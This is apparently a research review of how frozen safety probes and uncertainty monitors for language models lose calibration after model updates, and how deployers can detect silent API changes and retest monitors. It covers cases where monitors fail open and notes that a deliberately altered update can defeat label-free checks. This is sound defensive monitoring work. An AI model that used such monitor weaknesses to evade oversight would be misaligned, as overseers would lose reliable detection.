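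A preliminary run by Tsatsos, less fully recorded than the main study, gives the most direct comparison. The distilled models' activations were 16 to 38 degrees from those of their base models, about as far as the noise moved Sahoo and colleagues' embeddings, but they kept nearly all of the probe's ranking. Among real updates, quantisation is probably the most like random noise, and Duan found it did little harm, presumably because the rounding errors were small. Sahoo and colleagues caution that real updates may drift differently, and they list the size of drift in production as an unknown.

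### Why Duan and Tsatsos disagree

Even without the simulation, the results from real updates conflict. Probes kept working after distillation on 800,000 examples but often stopped working after Duan's small adapters were added, although the distillation should disturb a model more.

The monitored property explains part of this. Duan's refusal-compliance probe also uses XSTest, and its median change of −0.005 is within the range Tsatsos found, so the two studies roughly agree on the same prompts. Privacy probes also look fragile in other work. According to Shire and Kim, Das and Fioretto found that privacy probes trained on Qwen 2.5 7B became less accurate at most layers on its instruct version. Shire and Kim included that update in 18 tests of their own harmful-prompt probes on public updates, and AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058.

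But the property can't be the whole explanation. Shire and Kim also cite Bakker and Louizos, who used XSTest and found average falls of 5.1 to 9.7 points after training LoRA adapters on 256 or 512 examples of refusals. In Shire and Kim's LoRA experiments, the median fall was about 0.009, a quarter of Duan's, and they couldn't tell whether the model, the data or the amount of training caused the difference.

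The choice of layers and tokens may affect these results. Tsatsos, like Shire and Kim, mainly reports a layer chosen for the probe's performance before the update, as a sensible operator would. Duan counts six layers equally, and Bakker and Louizos average across layers, so weak layers affect their results more. But even the worst single layer in Tsatsos's study lost only 0.030. Tsatsos also averaged activations over the last eight tokens of a plain prompt, while Duan read one final token after the chat formatting. That token is close to the model's answer, where *Represented but misread* found the most reorganisation.

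Reinforcement learning alone barely changed the activations of the models Tsatsos tested, which other researchers had trained. Cosines with the original base models' activations were at least 0.9998, and the probe's AUROC changed by no more than 0.002. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) found that the weights of DeepMath-Zero-7B, which was also trained by reinforcement learning, changed little. On the paper's scaled measure, the model differed from its base by 0.004, compared with 0.337 for a 14-billion-parameter model distilled by DeepSeek. Tsatsos left the reinforcement-learning models out of the main study because they had changed too little to test whether a probe still works after a model changes.

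### Why an uncertainty probe could do worse

Probes seem to last better when they track the content of a prompt than when they track what the model will do with it. Duan argues that retraining a behaviour needn't damage the monitor for it, because safety training left the refusal-compliance probe nearly intact. But that probe's labels describe the prompt, not whether the model refuses. Du and colleagues studied refusal itself. Adding the instruct model's own refusal direction to its activations made it refuse every harmless request, while adding the base model's direction produced refusals only 8% of the time. Uncertainty about an answer is probably more like refusal than like prompt content, since it too depends on the model.

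Uncertainty probes are also less accurate to begin with. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026), the best hallucination probes had AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.87 before fine-tuning, close to those of Duan's fragile privacy probes. Retraining them after parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes LoRA, made some better and others worse, so Duan's 98% recovery from retraining may not apply to hallucination probes. Detectors that used only the model's outputs improved in nearly all settings.

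Probes that read a model's responses may degrade more than probes that read its prompts. In a small check of 12 cells, Duan found that AUROC fell by 0.082 for response probes and by 0.030 for prompt probes.

Finally, a probe can be out of date even if its readings stay the same. Suppose reinforcement learning leaves the hospital assistant's activations on a question almost unchanged but makes its ten sampled answers agree much more often. A frozen semantic entropy probe that reads the question would still show the old model's uncertainty. That reading could catch errors that sampling now misses if the new model has only settled on one guess, but it would give the pharmacist a false alarm if the model has learned the answer.

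## Does a threshold set before an update still give the promised false-alarm rate?

A threshold set before an update often doesn't give the promised false-alarm rate afterwards. Shire and Kim set thresholds so that probes for harmful prompts would flag 1% of harmless ones, then updated the models. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests, and in one it fell to about a twentieth of its earlier value. The probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones about as well as before, so an operator who checked only AUROC would have missed the change. No comparable study of entropy monitors seems to exist, and only some of these findings apply to them.

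### How the test worked

Each probe was a logistic regression on a model's activations, averaged over the prompt's tokens. Shire and Kim trained it five times on 2,000 harmful and 2,000 benign prompts, holding out a different fifth each time, and picked the layer where it did best on the held-out prompts. They then ran a separate set of benign prompts through the old model and chose the lowest threshold that flagged no more than 1% of them. After the update, they kept the probe and its threshold unchanged and counted how many benign prompts crossed the threshold.

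A threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate depends on very few prompts. With 1,000 benign prompts, it sits near the tenth-highest score, so replacing a few borderline prompts moves it. Even if the model doesn't change, the threshold's true false-positive rate varies with the sample of prompts, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points.

To average out this luck, the researchers pooled the benign prompts for setting the threshold with those for testing it and re-split the pool at random 1,000 times. For each split, they set a new threshold using the old model's scores on one part, then used the other part to calculate the ratio of the false-positive rate after the update to the rate before it. The ratios below are averages over these splits. As a control, they ran one model with identical weights on two types of graphics card, and the ratio stayed within 0.3% of 1.

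### When base models become assistants

The first phase covered seven updates. Six turned a base model into the developer's instruct version, and the seventh replaced the Llama 3 base model with the Llama 3.1 base model. The prompts came from Aegis 2.0 and, for two of the updates, also from WildGuardMix. Both are public collections of prompts labelled as harmful or benign.

| Update | Prompts | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Detection before | Detection after |
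|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to instruct | Aegis | 17.4 | 40% | 79% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to instruct | WildGuardMix | 9.5 | 71% | 89% |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruct | Aegis | 6.8 | 41% | 68% |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | Aegis | 3.2 | 42% | 57% |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to instruct | Aegis | 3.1 | 38% | 57% |
| Llama 3 8B, base to instruct | Aegis | 2.4 | 42% | 54% |
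| Llama 3.1 8B, base to instruct | Aegis | 2.2 | 41% | 54% |
| Llama 3 8B, base to instruct | WildGuardMix | 2.1 | 70% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to instruct | Aegis | 1.6 | 37% | 43% |

Eight of the nine tests failed closed. In the worst one, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The table's ratio is higher than 15 because it averages the ratios from individual splits.) Suppose a service using the Mistral model from that test receives 10,000 prompts a day, 100 of them harmful. Before the update, the probe catches 40 harmful prompts and flags about 100 harmless ones. After the update, it catches 79 but flags about 1,500 harmless ones, so the share of its alarms that are correct falls from 28% to 5%.

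AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.917 to 0.911. With an AUROC that high, the normal curves described earlier would give a detection rate of about 36% at the old false-positive rate and 81% at the new one, close to the measured rates. The update therefore left the trade-off between detection and false alarms almost unchanged but moved the monitor to a different point on it.

The smaller ratios are less certain. For three of the eight failures, all in Llama models, the range across the splits included ratios below 2. Shire and Kim also tested whether each frozen threshold missed its 1% target by more after the update than it already had by chance on the old model. On the Aegis prompts, the miss was clearly larger only for the Mistral and Gemma updates.

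Choosing a looser threshold doesn't solve the problem. When the researchers set thresholds for 5% false positives, the ratios were smaller and only five of the 18 tests failed closed. The worst ratio dropped to 5.2, so the monitor still flagged about a quarter of benign prompts. But the test against chance detected damage in six of the seven Aegis updates, up from two. The researchers can't explain why the two measures disagree.

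The false-positive rate can also rise when two models are very similar overall. It tripled between the base versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, even though they scored at least 0.993 at every layer on a common measure of activation similarity, where 1 means a perfect match.

### A monitor that went quiet

For the second phase, the researchers fixed a rule for choosing updates before they had any results. They used it to select four new instruct-model releases and five individual post-training steps, and tested all nine on WildGuardMix.

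| Update | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Detection before | Detection after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B, base to supervised fine-tuning | 5.9 | 71% | 90% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 2.3 | 77% | 84% |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | 1.2 | 73% | 74% |
| OLMo 2 7B, DPO to final | 1.06 | 83% | 84% |
| OLMo 2 7B, supervised fine-tuning to DPO | 1.05 | 83% | 84% |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct to Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 1.03 | 74% | 70% |
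| Tulu 3 8B, DPO to final | 0.91 | 83% | 81% |
| Tulu 3 8B, supervised fine-tuning to DPO | 0.78 | 83% | 78% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 74% | 37% |

The Mistral release in the last row is the only one that failed open. Its false-positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its earlier value and its detection rate halved, while AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. At the service with 10,000 prompts a day, alarms would drop from about 173 to 42 and missed harmful prompts would rise from 26 to 63. The operator would mainly notice fewer complaints. This release also changed how the model encodes word positions and how far back it can attend, so the new weights may not be the only cause. We also can't tell from one case how often monitors fail this way.

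The four later steps of post-training, from supervised fine-tuning through DPO to the final model in OLMo 2 and Tulu 3, all had mild effects. Their ratios stayed between 0.78 and 1.06, and detection never changed by more than five points. The Phi update's effect was also mild on average, but the probe raised 2.2 times as many false alarms as before on XSTest's safe but alarming-sounding prompts. The increase on these prompts was far larger in the first phase's Mistral update, where the share that the probe flagged at one middle layer rose from 5% to 48%. An operator whose users often write such prompts would need to test on them separately.

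The direction of failure can depend on where the probe reads. When Shire and Kim read the last position of the formatted prompt instead of averaging over the user's message, three second-phase updates failed open and none failed closed. The ratio fell from 2.3 to just under 0.5 for Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, and from 1.03 to 0.24 for Qwen2 to Qwen2.5. They also chose the layers again for this version, so the position may not explain all of the difference. The result is still relevant to semantic entropy probes, which read the last token of the question or the answer.

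### Why the two phases can't be compared

The design can't establish that turning a base model into an assistant is more dangerous than updating an existing assistant, even though the first phase had eight failures out of nine and the second had three out of nine. In the first phase, every model, including the instruct versions, received prompts without a chat template. In the second, instruct models received prompts in their own templates, and the probe averaged over the user's message only. The first phase also had no written rule for choosing its updates, and most of its prompts were different from those in the second.

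Three second-phase updates, including the two that failed closed, changed both the weights and the template text around the user's message. Llama 3.1, for example, adds a default system message that Llama 3 didn't have. A researcher would want to separate the two effects, but an operator usually has to deal with both because the new weights and template arrive together.

An anonymous 2026 submission that Shire and Kim cite gives some outside support for the idea that base models are riskier starting points. It found that updating a post-trained model changed the false-positive rate of a 5% threshold less than updating a base model did.

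A more controlled experiment suggests that the content of the training data matters. The researchers trained adapters for the Mistral base model on either Alpaca (general instructions) or PKU-SafeRLHF (safety examples). After 25 training steps on Alpaca, the false-positive rate was typically off target by a factor of 1.6 across the layers. After 25 steps on the safety examples, the factor was about 10. Training for 100 or 400 steps threw the rate off less than training for 25, so a short fine-tuning run isn't necessarily safe. Each adapter came from a single run, so another run could give different figures.

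The researchers suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the probe's harmful side. This shift might also explain why so many assistants in the first phase failed closed. It is compatible with Duan's finding that safety training left the refusal-compliance probe nearly intact, because that finding was about ranking.

### A check that needs no new labels

An operator who kept the benign prompts from setting the threshold can estimate the new false-positive rate by running them through the updated model. Shire and Kim compute the mean and standard deviation of their scores before the update (μ₀ and σ₀) and after it (μ₁ and σ₁). With the threshold at T, the estimated change is

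estimated ratio = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)].

The check raises a flag if this ratio is at least 2 or at most 0.5. Suppose the threshold is 2.326 and the benign scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before the update. If the update changes the mean to 0.3 and the standard deviation to 1.1, the estimated false-positive rate rises from 1% to 3.3%, so the check raises a flag.

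The researchers tested the check on 156 combinations of update, prompt set and layer from the first phase. They counted a case as damaged if the measured false-alarm rate on other benign prompts had at least doubled or fallen by at least half, which was true of about 103 cases in a typical split. They compared the check with three alternatives. The first counts how many stored prompts cross the threshold before and after the update. The second, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, tests for any difference between the old and new score distributions. The third uses Duan's criteria and flags a probe if its AUROC fell by at least 0.05 or ended below 0.70.

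| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Sound cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from mean and spread | 92% | 90% |
| Direct count | 94% | 89% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 97% | 54% |
| AUROC criteria | 2% | 100% |

The AUROC criteria missed nearly every damaged case. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was too sensitive and flagged almost half of the sound cases, because with 1,000 prompts it can detect small changes in the middle of the distribution that hardly affect the top 1%.

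The direct count did about as well as the formula and is easier to explain. But when only 200 prompts were stored, the formula separated damaged from sound cases better. Counting is less reliable with so few prompts because only about two lie above a 1% threshold, so one more or less changes the count by half. The formula uses the mean and standard deviation of all 200.

These success rates probably won't hold everywhere. The 156 cases come from only seven updates, and the results varied between them. For Qwen2.5, the check found about one damaged layer in three, and for Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, it flagged two of the three sound layers. Damage was also common in this sample. If only one update in ten were damaging, half of all flags would be false at the same rates. That may be acceptable, because the operator only has to run a retest after a false flag.

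The check also uses only benign prompts, so it can measure the false-alarm rate but not the detection rate. To find out whether detection has fallen, an operator has to rerun stored harmful prompts too. Shire and Kim showed that a deliberately altered update can defeat the label-free checks, so passing them provides little assurance when an update comes from an untrusted source.

### What carries over to entropy monitors

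Entropy monitors have the same problem, because they also compare a score with a fixed number. *When Should LLMs Reason?* (2026) uses a threshold on an entropy-based score to decide how a model should handle a question. The best threshold was 32 for three instruct models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, 39 for a larger Qwen model, and between 10 and 30 for models that tend to write at length. A threshold can therefore sometimes still work after the model changes, but an operator can't assume that it will.

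A threshold that gives the promised false-alarm rate on one model may not give it on another. In *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026), a small model acts as a gate that decides when an assistant should step in. Across six candidate gates, the threshold that gave a 2% false-alarm rate varied more than threefold. When Gemma-3-270M, one of the six, used another gate's threshold, it lost 28 points of F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall. Swapping one model for another is a bigger change than most updates.

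An update that barely changes AUROC may not be mild for a fixed threshold, because it can still make the model's probabilities more extreme. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested the step from supervised fine-tuning to preference training in four model families, including OLMo 2 and Tulu 3. For each model, Moon found the temperature, which is the number the logits must be divided by for the probabilities to best match the outcomes on multiple-choice questions. A higher temperature means that the original probabilities were more extreme. The temperature rose from 1.49 to 2.66 in OLMo 2 and from 2.13 to 3.12 in Tulu 3, while accuracy hardly changed and AUROC moved by at most 0.016.

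Suppose OLMo 2 has a 73% chance of being right on a question with two options. At those temperatures, its confidence would be about 82% before preference training and 93% after it. A monitor that flags answers below 90% confidence would stop flagging this one, even though it is no more likely to be right. Preference training changed the harm probe's false-positive rate by only 5%.

Entropy monitors may fail in the opposite direction from most of the harm probes, which failed closed. Preference training and reinforcement learning tend to lower entropy, which makes an entropy monitor fail open, though there are exceptions, such as the Qwen3-4B-Instruct adapter that Haj Ahmed and colleagues trained.

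The label-free check would have to be adapted for an entropy monitor. A monitor that flags wrong answers would need a reference set of right answers instead of benign prompts. An update can change which of the model's answers are right, so the operator would have to regrade them before running the check, which would then no longer be label-free.

The formula also assumes roughly normal scores, and semantic entropy from ten samples is far from normal. Suppose that before an update, 90% of right answers score zero, 9% score 0.33 (the samples split nine to one) and 1% score 0.67 (six to four). A threshold of 0.5 then has a false-positive rate of 1%. After the update the shares are 85%, 14% and 1%. The false-positive rate is still 1%, but the formula estimates a thirteenfold increase because the mean and standard deviation have both risen. Counting the right answers that score above the threshold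 would avoid this error.

Finally, the stored questions have to resemble the ones users ask. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) kept the model fixed and changed the questions. They used 500 graded answers to set thresholds for 19 uncertainty scores, aiming for a given detection rate. They then measured the gap between the target rate and the actual rate on trivia questions, averaged over all possible targets. For Llama 3 8B, the gap for semantic entropy was 3.5 percentage points when the thresholds were set on other questions from the same trivia set and 7.3 points when they were set on school maths questions. For stated confidence, the gaps were 17 and 28 points. Fifteen of the 19 scores had a gap of more than 10 points in at least one setting.

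## How can a shift be noticed when the update is not announced, and how many cases does it take?

A deployer can detect many unannounced updates by sending the model the same prompts on a schedule and comparing the outputs, sometimes for only a few dollars a year. This comparison can show that something changed, but not whether the monitor still works. To measure the monitor's detection rate, someone has to grade answers, typically about 1,400 if one answer in ten is wrong.

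### What the customer of a hosted model knows

Suppose the hospital rents its assistant through a provider's interface. The hospital sends questions to a named model and gets back text, perhaps with some token probabilities. The name may be an alias that the provider can point to a new model at any time. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) gives the example of "deepseek-chat", a name that stayed the same for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases.

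One study examined what nine providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, disclose about changes to their models. All nine offered versioned names, but only two published a list showing which version each alias currently points to. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a request is the one described in the safety documents. A customer who requests a fixed version therefore avoids planned replacements but has to trust the provider about everything else, including hidden instructions and numerical precision. Of seven companies that host other developers' models, only Together AI disclosed its quantisation settings. Another host, Replicate, identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents, so a customer can check that it hasn't changed.

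Providers can also miss changes in their own systems. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak and went undetected for weeks.

### Detecting that something changed

The cheapest test needs an interface that returns log-probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and request one token in reply. The log-probabilities wobble even when the model stays the same, partly because servers process requests in batches of varying size. The test therefore collects ten replies from each of two periods, averages each token's log-probability within each period, and computes

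S = (1/n) Σ |average in period 1 − average in period 2|, summed over the n tokens.

It then shuffles the twenty replies between the periods many times, recomputing S each time. If the real S is larger than nearly all the recomputed values, the test reports a change.

On 290 altered versions of five small models, this test had an AUROC of 0.915, meaning a 91.5% chance that a changed model gets a higher S than an unchanged one. Hourly testing would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. Rerunning 100 algebra questions had an AUROC of 0.878 and would cost $332. The method in *Model Equality Testing* (2024), which compares sampled text, had an AUROC of 0.670 and would cost $146.

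Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. An operator with a token-entropy monitor needs log-probabilities anyway. For everyone else, Chauvin and colleagues developed B3IT, which needs only the model's text output. It searches for prompts where two tokens are almost equally likely to come first, so that even a tiny change in the weights makes the model pick the same one every time. If an unchanged model picks each token half the time, three samples from one prompt match by chance in a quarter of cases, but the samples match on all five prompts in a test only once in 1,024 tests. B3IT reached an AUROC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year, while the best earlier text-only method cost $67 to reach 0.88. The search found no suitable prompts on 22% of 131 commercial endpoints.

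On live services, log-probability tracking flagged 37 suspected changes across 189 endpoints in more than four months, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. B3IT flagged eight across 53 endpoints in 23 days, or about 2.4 per endpoint per year. The two rates are hard to compare because B3IT's endpoints were mostly cheap ones and the two studies defined a change differently. Few of the changes were confirmed, but Together AI's public changelog corroborated one of B3IT's eight, a redirect of requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

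A test that runs every hour needs a very low false-positive rate, even if its AUROC is high. It runs 8,760 times a year, so a 1% false-positive rate would produce about 88 false alarms a year. For the live endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues therefore required S to be at least twelve standard deviations above its recent average, a rule that will miss small changes. Adapters were the hardest kind of update to detect, even in the controlled experiments. One training step with LoRA moved the weights of a small Qwen model about 3,000 times less than one step of full fine-tuning. The learning rate was very low, so adapters trained at the usual rates are probably easier to detect.

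Larger sets of prompts can reveal more kinds of change. *You've Changed* (2025) compares features of text collected at different times. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, send 800 short requests from a fixed prompt set every few hours and compare embeddings of the replies with a stored baseline. In their controlled tests, this method detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and 8-bit quantisation on the first run after each change, but it took 18 runs to detect a drop in sampling temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

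That slow detection matters for semantic entropy, which depends directly on the temperature. Suppose one of two answers leads by 1 logit. Ten samples all agree 12% of the time at a temperature of 0.7 and 18% of the time at 0.6. A semantic entropy monitor would start missing more errors well before this test raised an alarm.

A harmless change can also trigger an alarm. When Leshin and colleagues detected a change at the host Parasail, the company confirmed that it had switched hardware after a physical failure. Such a switch doesn't necessarily affect a monitor's error rates. Some hosts also change so often that there is no stable version to test. In November 2025, nearly every run on DeepInfra's copy of the model Kimi K2 triggered an alarm, while the copy hosted by the model's developer, Moonshot, triggered none.

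### Counting changed decisions

To check the monitor more directly, an operator can run a fixed set of questions through the whole system on a schedule and record what the monitor decides. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a statistic for comparing consecutive versions:

D = P(decision by the old version ≠ decision by the new version),

where the decision might be to answer, abstain or call a human. Suppose the hospital reruns 1,000 questions after a suspected update. The monitor now flags 12 that it used to pass and passes 2 that it used to flag, so D is 14/1,000, or 1.4%. D treats both directions alike, so the operator should also count them separately. If decisions were equally likely to change either way, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would happen only about 1.3% of the time, so this monitor has probably started raising more alarms.

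Some of a monitor's decisions change between runs even when the model stays the same. For example, a semantic entropy monitor might flag a question when its ten samples split eight to two or more evenly. If the model gives its most common answer 90% of the time, the monitor flags the question in 26% of runs, and two runs produce different decisions 39% of the time. An operator therefore needs to run the old version at least twice before the provider replaces it, to learn how large D is without an update.

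D also misses changes in what the assistant says, as Abbas and colleagues acknowledge. If the assistant used to say G12C in all ten samples and now says G12D in all ten, the monitor passes both answers and D doesn't change, even though a nurse now gets the wrong target for sotorasib. A high D doesn't prove that the monitor got worse either, since it may be flagging answers that the update made wrong. An operator who already knows that the stored cases are benign can also use their scores in Shire and Kim's estimate of the new false-positive rate.

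### Tests that can be read at any time

Repeating an ordinary statistical test makes false alarms accumulate. If a hospital runs an independent test every day at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm reaches 51% after two weeks and is nearly 100% after a year. Sequential tests avoid this by combining evidence in a way that stays valid however often the hospital checks the results.

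One way to build such a test is to bet against the claim that nothing has changed. Suppose the claim is that the monitor flags 1% of benign cases. The operator starts with one imaginary dollar and multiplies it by 3 whenever the monitor flags a benign case, and by 0.97/0.99 whenever it doesn't. If the claim is true, the average multiplier is

0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.97/0.99) = 1,

so the bet is fair, and the chance that the dollar ever grows to 20 is at most 1/20. The operator can check the balance after every case and raise an alarm at 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the test. If the false-positive rate has risen to 3%, the balance typically reaches 20 after about 250 benign cases.

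That bet would never detect a drop in the monitor's flag rate. The operator would need a second bet that grows slightly with each unflagged case, for instance one whose value is multiplied by 0.997/0.99 when a case is not flagged and by 0.3 when it is. Even if the monitor stopped flagging benign cases altogether, this bet would take 426 benign cases to reach 20.

PITMonitor applies the same idea to calibration. As Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, explains, it first computes the probability that the model had assigned to outcomes at or below the one that occurred. If the relation between forecasts and outcomes is stable, each new value is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking of the earlier ones. PITMonitor bets that new values will land where recent ones have tended to land, which pays off only if the ranks have stopped being evenly spread. Because nobody knows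 when a change will begin, it divides its starting money among all possible start times. After case t, its balance is

M(t) = e(t) × (M(t−1) + 1/(t(t+1))),

where e(t) is the latest bet's multiplier and the fraction is the money set aside for a change starting at t. The alarm again comes at 20.

Farran tested the detector on 10,000 simulated streams, each with 2,500 cases before a change and 2,500 after. In 3.8% of streams, a false alarm ended the stream before the change. The detector caught the change in all the others (96.2%), but the delay varied. The table compares the detector with ADWIN, an older one.

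| Kind of change | Mean delay, PITMonitor (cases) | Mean delay, ADWIN (cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden, affecting all inputs | 77 | 27 |
| Gradual, affecting all inputs | 189 | 27 |
| Starting in some inputs and expanding in steps | 1,919 | 115 |

ADWIN detected shifts faster in all three settings and had fewer false alarms (0.9%), but it has no guarantee for monitoring that continues indefinitely. On this evidence, an operator who wants that guarantee would have to accept slower detection.

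The third row may be the closest to a model update that first harms answers about one class of drugs. PITMonitor needs the outcome of every case, so the hospital would have to grade each answer the monitor uses. At 20 graded answers a day, a delay of 77 cases is about four days, and a delay of 1,919 is more than three months. The delay can also grow after a long stable period, because the new data has more old data to outweigh. An alarm doesn't show whether calibration got worse or better, though the values PITMonitor has collected can help show which. All of these results come from a simulated regression problem, and right-or-wrong grades of a language model's answers would be coarser than the numerical outcomes used there.

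Betting also works without grades if the aim is only to detect a change in behaviour. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) gives the same prompts to an old and a new model, scores each reply for toxicity, and has a small neural network bet on the difference. The test divides the balance by e^ε for each prompt, where ε is a set tolerance, so that differences too small to matter don't build up into an alarm. With zero tolerance and 2,000 prompts, it detected almost 80% of even the least altered versions of Llama 3 8B, and false alarms stayed below 5%. An operator could replace toxicity with the monitor's own doubt score, which would show that the scores had changed but not whether the change was justified.

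After an alarm, the old threshold no longer has a guarantee. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that operators may then need to suspend earlier calibration guarantees and rebuild them for the new conditions.

### Watching a classifier's estimated errors

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, replace most of the grading with estimates. They monitor a safety classifier that labels each exchange with a chatbot as safe or unsafe. Probes on the classifier's activations estimate the chance that each label is correct, with one probe for "safe" labels and another for "unsafe" ones. The alarm sounds when low estimates remain more frequent than they were in normal traffic.

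The researchers tested this by mixing in a type of harmful content that the probes hadn't seen, raising its share steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 exchanges. The alarm based on correctness estimates went off in all 100 runs, typically when the share had reached 11.5%. By then, about 7,300 exchanges had passed since the new content first appeared, and roughly 420 of them contained it. On clean traffic, this alarm went off falsely 14 times in 90 runs. A simpler test on the classifier's scores also detected all 100 changes, slightly later (at a share of 13.4%) but with no false alarms in 90 runs.

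The experiment changed the traffic but not the classifier. After a model update, the probes would run on activations they weren't trained on, and their estimates could be wrong just when the operator needs them. The probes also require access to those activations, which customers of a hosted model don't have. Resetting the baseline after each alarm can make the monitor miss later changes. When Sandoval and Topcu introduced several types of harmful traffic in succession and treated each earlier one as normal, two later types raised no alarm.

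### How many cases a retest needs

An operator who counts 10 false alarms in 1,000 benign cases has measured a rate of 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%.

Counting false alarms on benign cases is often too imprecise to detect a failure. Suppose a monitor's normal false alarm rate is 1%, and the operator concludes that the rate has risen if 1,000 benign cases produce 18 or more alarms. This rule detects a doubled rate only about 70% of the time. Failing open is harder to detect because there are fewer alarms to count. Treating four or fewer alarms as a sign that the rate has fallen would detect a halved rate about 44% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time, with a similar risk of a false conclusion, takes about 2,500 benign cases. With 200 cases, even an intact monitor has a 13% chance of raising no false alarms.

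To estimate a detection rate p to within a margin m with 95% confidence, an operator needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/m²

cases that deserve an alarm. For a 90% detection rate and a margin of 5 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.09/0.0025, or about 140. A team with a monitor for harmful prompts can reuse 140 stored ones. The hospital has to find 140 wrong answers from the new model, and most of its answers are right.

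| Detection rate | Wrong answers needed | Answers to grade if 10% are wrong | Answers to grade if 2% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 140 | 1,400 | 7,000 |
| 57% | 380 | 3,800 | 19,000 |

A more accurate model takes more grading to retest. The pharmacist's existing workload can't supply these numbers, because it contains only flagged answers. Sandoval and Topcu faced the same limit when they graded 300 exchanges to test each repair. Only the unsafe exchanges counted towards the detection rate, so its standard error was still 3 to 7 percentage points.

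A monitor can get a perfect score on a small test and still miss bad cases in use. If it misses a share m of bad cases, the chance that it misses none of 100 is (1 − m)^100. That chance is about 5% when m is 3%, so a test with no misses in 100 bad cases can't rule out a 3% miss rate. Ruling out a 1% miss rate takes about 300 bad cases without a miss. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that deployers test each new model before accepting it, and reports a trial of this procedure on several Claude models with 25 prompts. A test of that size can expose a gross failure, but if all 25 prompts were bad cases and a monitor caught every one, its true miss rate could still be 11%.

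## How does medicine repair a prediction model whose risks have drifted?

Medical risk models often still rank patients well even after their predicted probabilities have become wrong. Statisticians therefore usually start by adjusting the probabilities to match recent outcomes, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Larger changes sometimes work better, but they need many more recorded outcomes. Updating a model that hasn't drifted can make it worse.

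The comparison with language models isn't exact. A hospital's risk formula usually stays fixed while patients and treatments change, whereas a frozen monitor is applied to a model that has itself changed. In both cases, a given score may no longer correspond to the same risk.

### How a heart surgery score came to overstate deaths

EuroSCORE, which dates from 1999, estimates a patient's chance of dying in hospital after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes its record over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died and the average predicted risk was 5.6%. By the end, 2.8% died and the average predicted risk was 7.6%, so the score went from predicting about a third more deaths than occurred to predicting nearly three times as many. Its AUROC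 (which medical papers call the c-statistic) stayed between 0.79 and 0.85.

This growing gap between predicted and observed risk is called calibration drift. Surgeons were operating on older patients, which raised the predictions, while better care reduced deaths. *Cardiac surgery in older patients* shows the same pattern in a national series from 2002 to 2016. Among patients in their seventies, the average EuroSCORE prediction rose from 7.9% to 10.6%, while the actual death rate fell from 5.1% to 3.0%.

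Hospital models for other conditions have drifted too. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study that built several models to predict kidney injury from 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals and followed them until 2012. Their AUROCs stayed at roughly 0.75, but all of them increasingly overstated the risk as the actual rate of injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. According to *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, a thesis on veterans' hospital admissions, random forests and neural networks drifted less than regression models.

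A model whose risks have drifted can still rank patients correctly, because many changes affect most patients in a similar way. If better care halves everyone's odds of dying, every prediction is too high but the order of the patients is the same. The inaccurate risks still lead to worse decisions. If doctors recommend a prostate biopsy whenever the predicted risk of serious cancer is at least 10%, a model that overstates the risk will lead to many unnecessary biopsies. Shire and Kim's frozen probes failed in the same way. Their AUROC barely changed, but they raised the wrong number of alarms.

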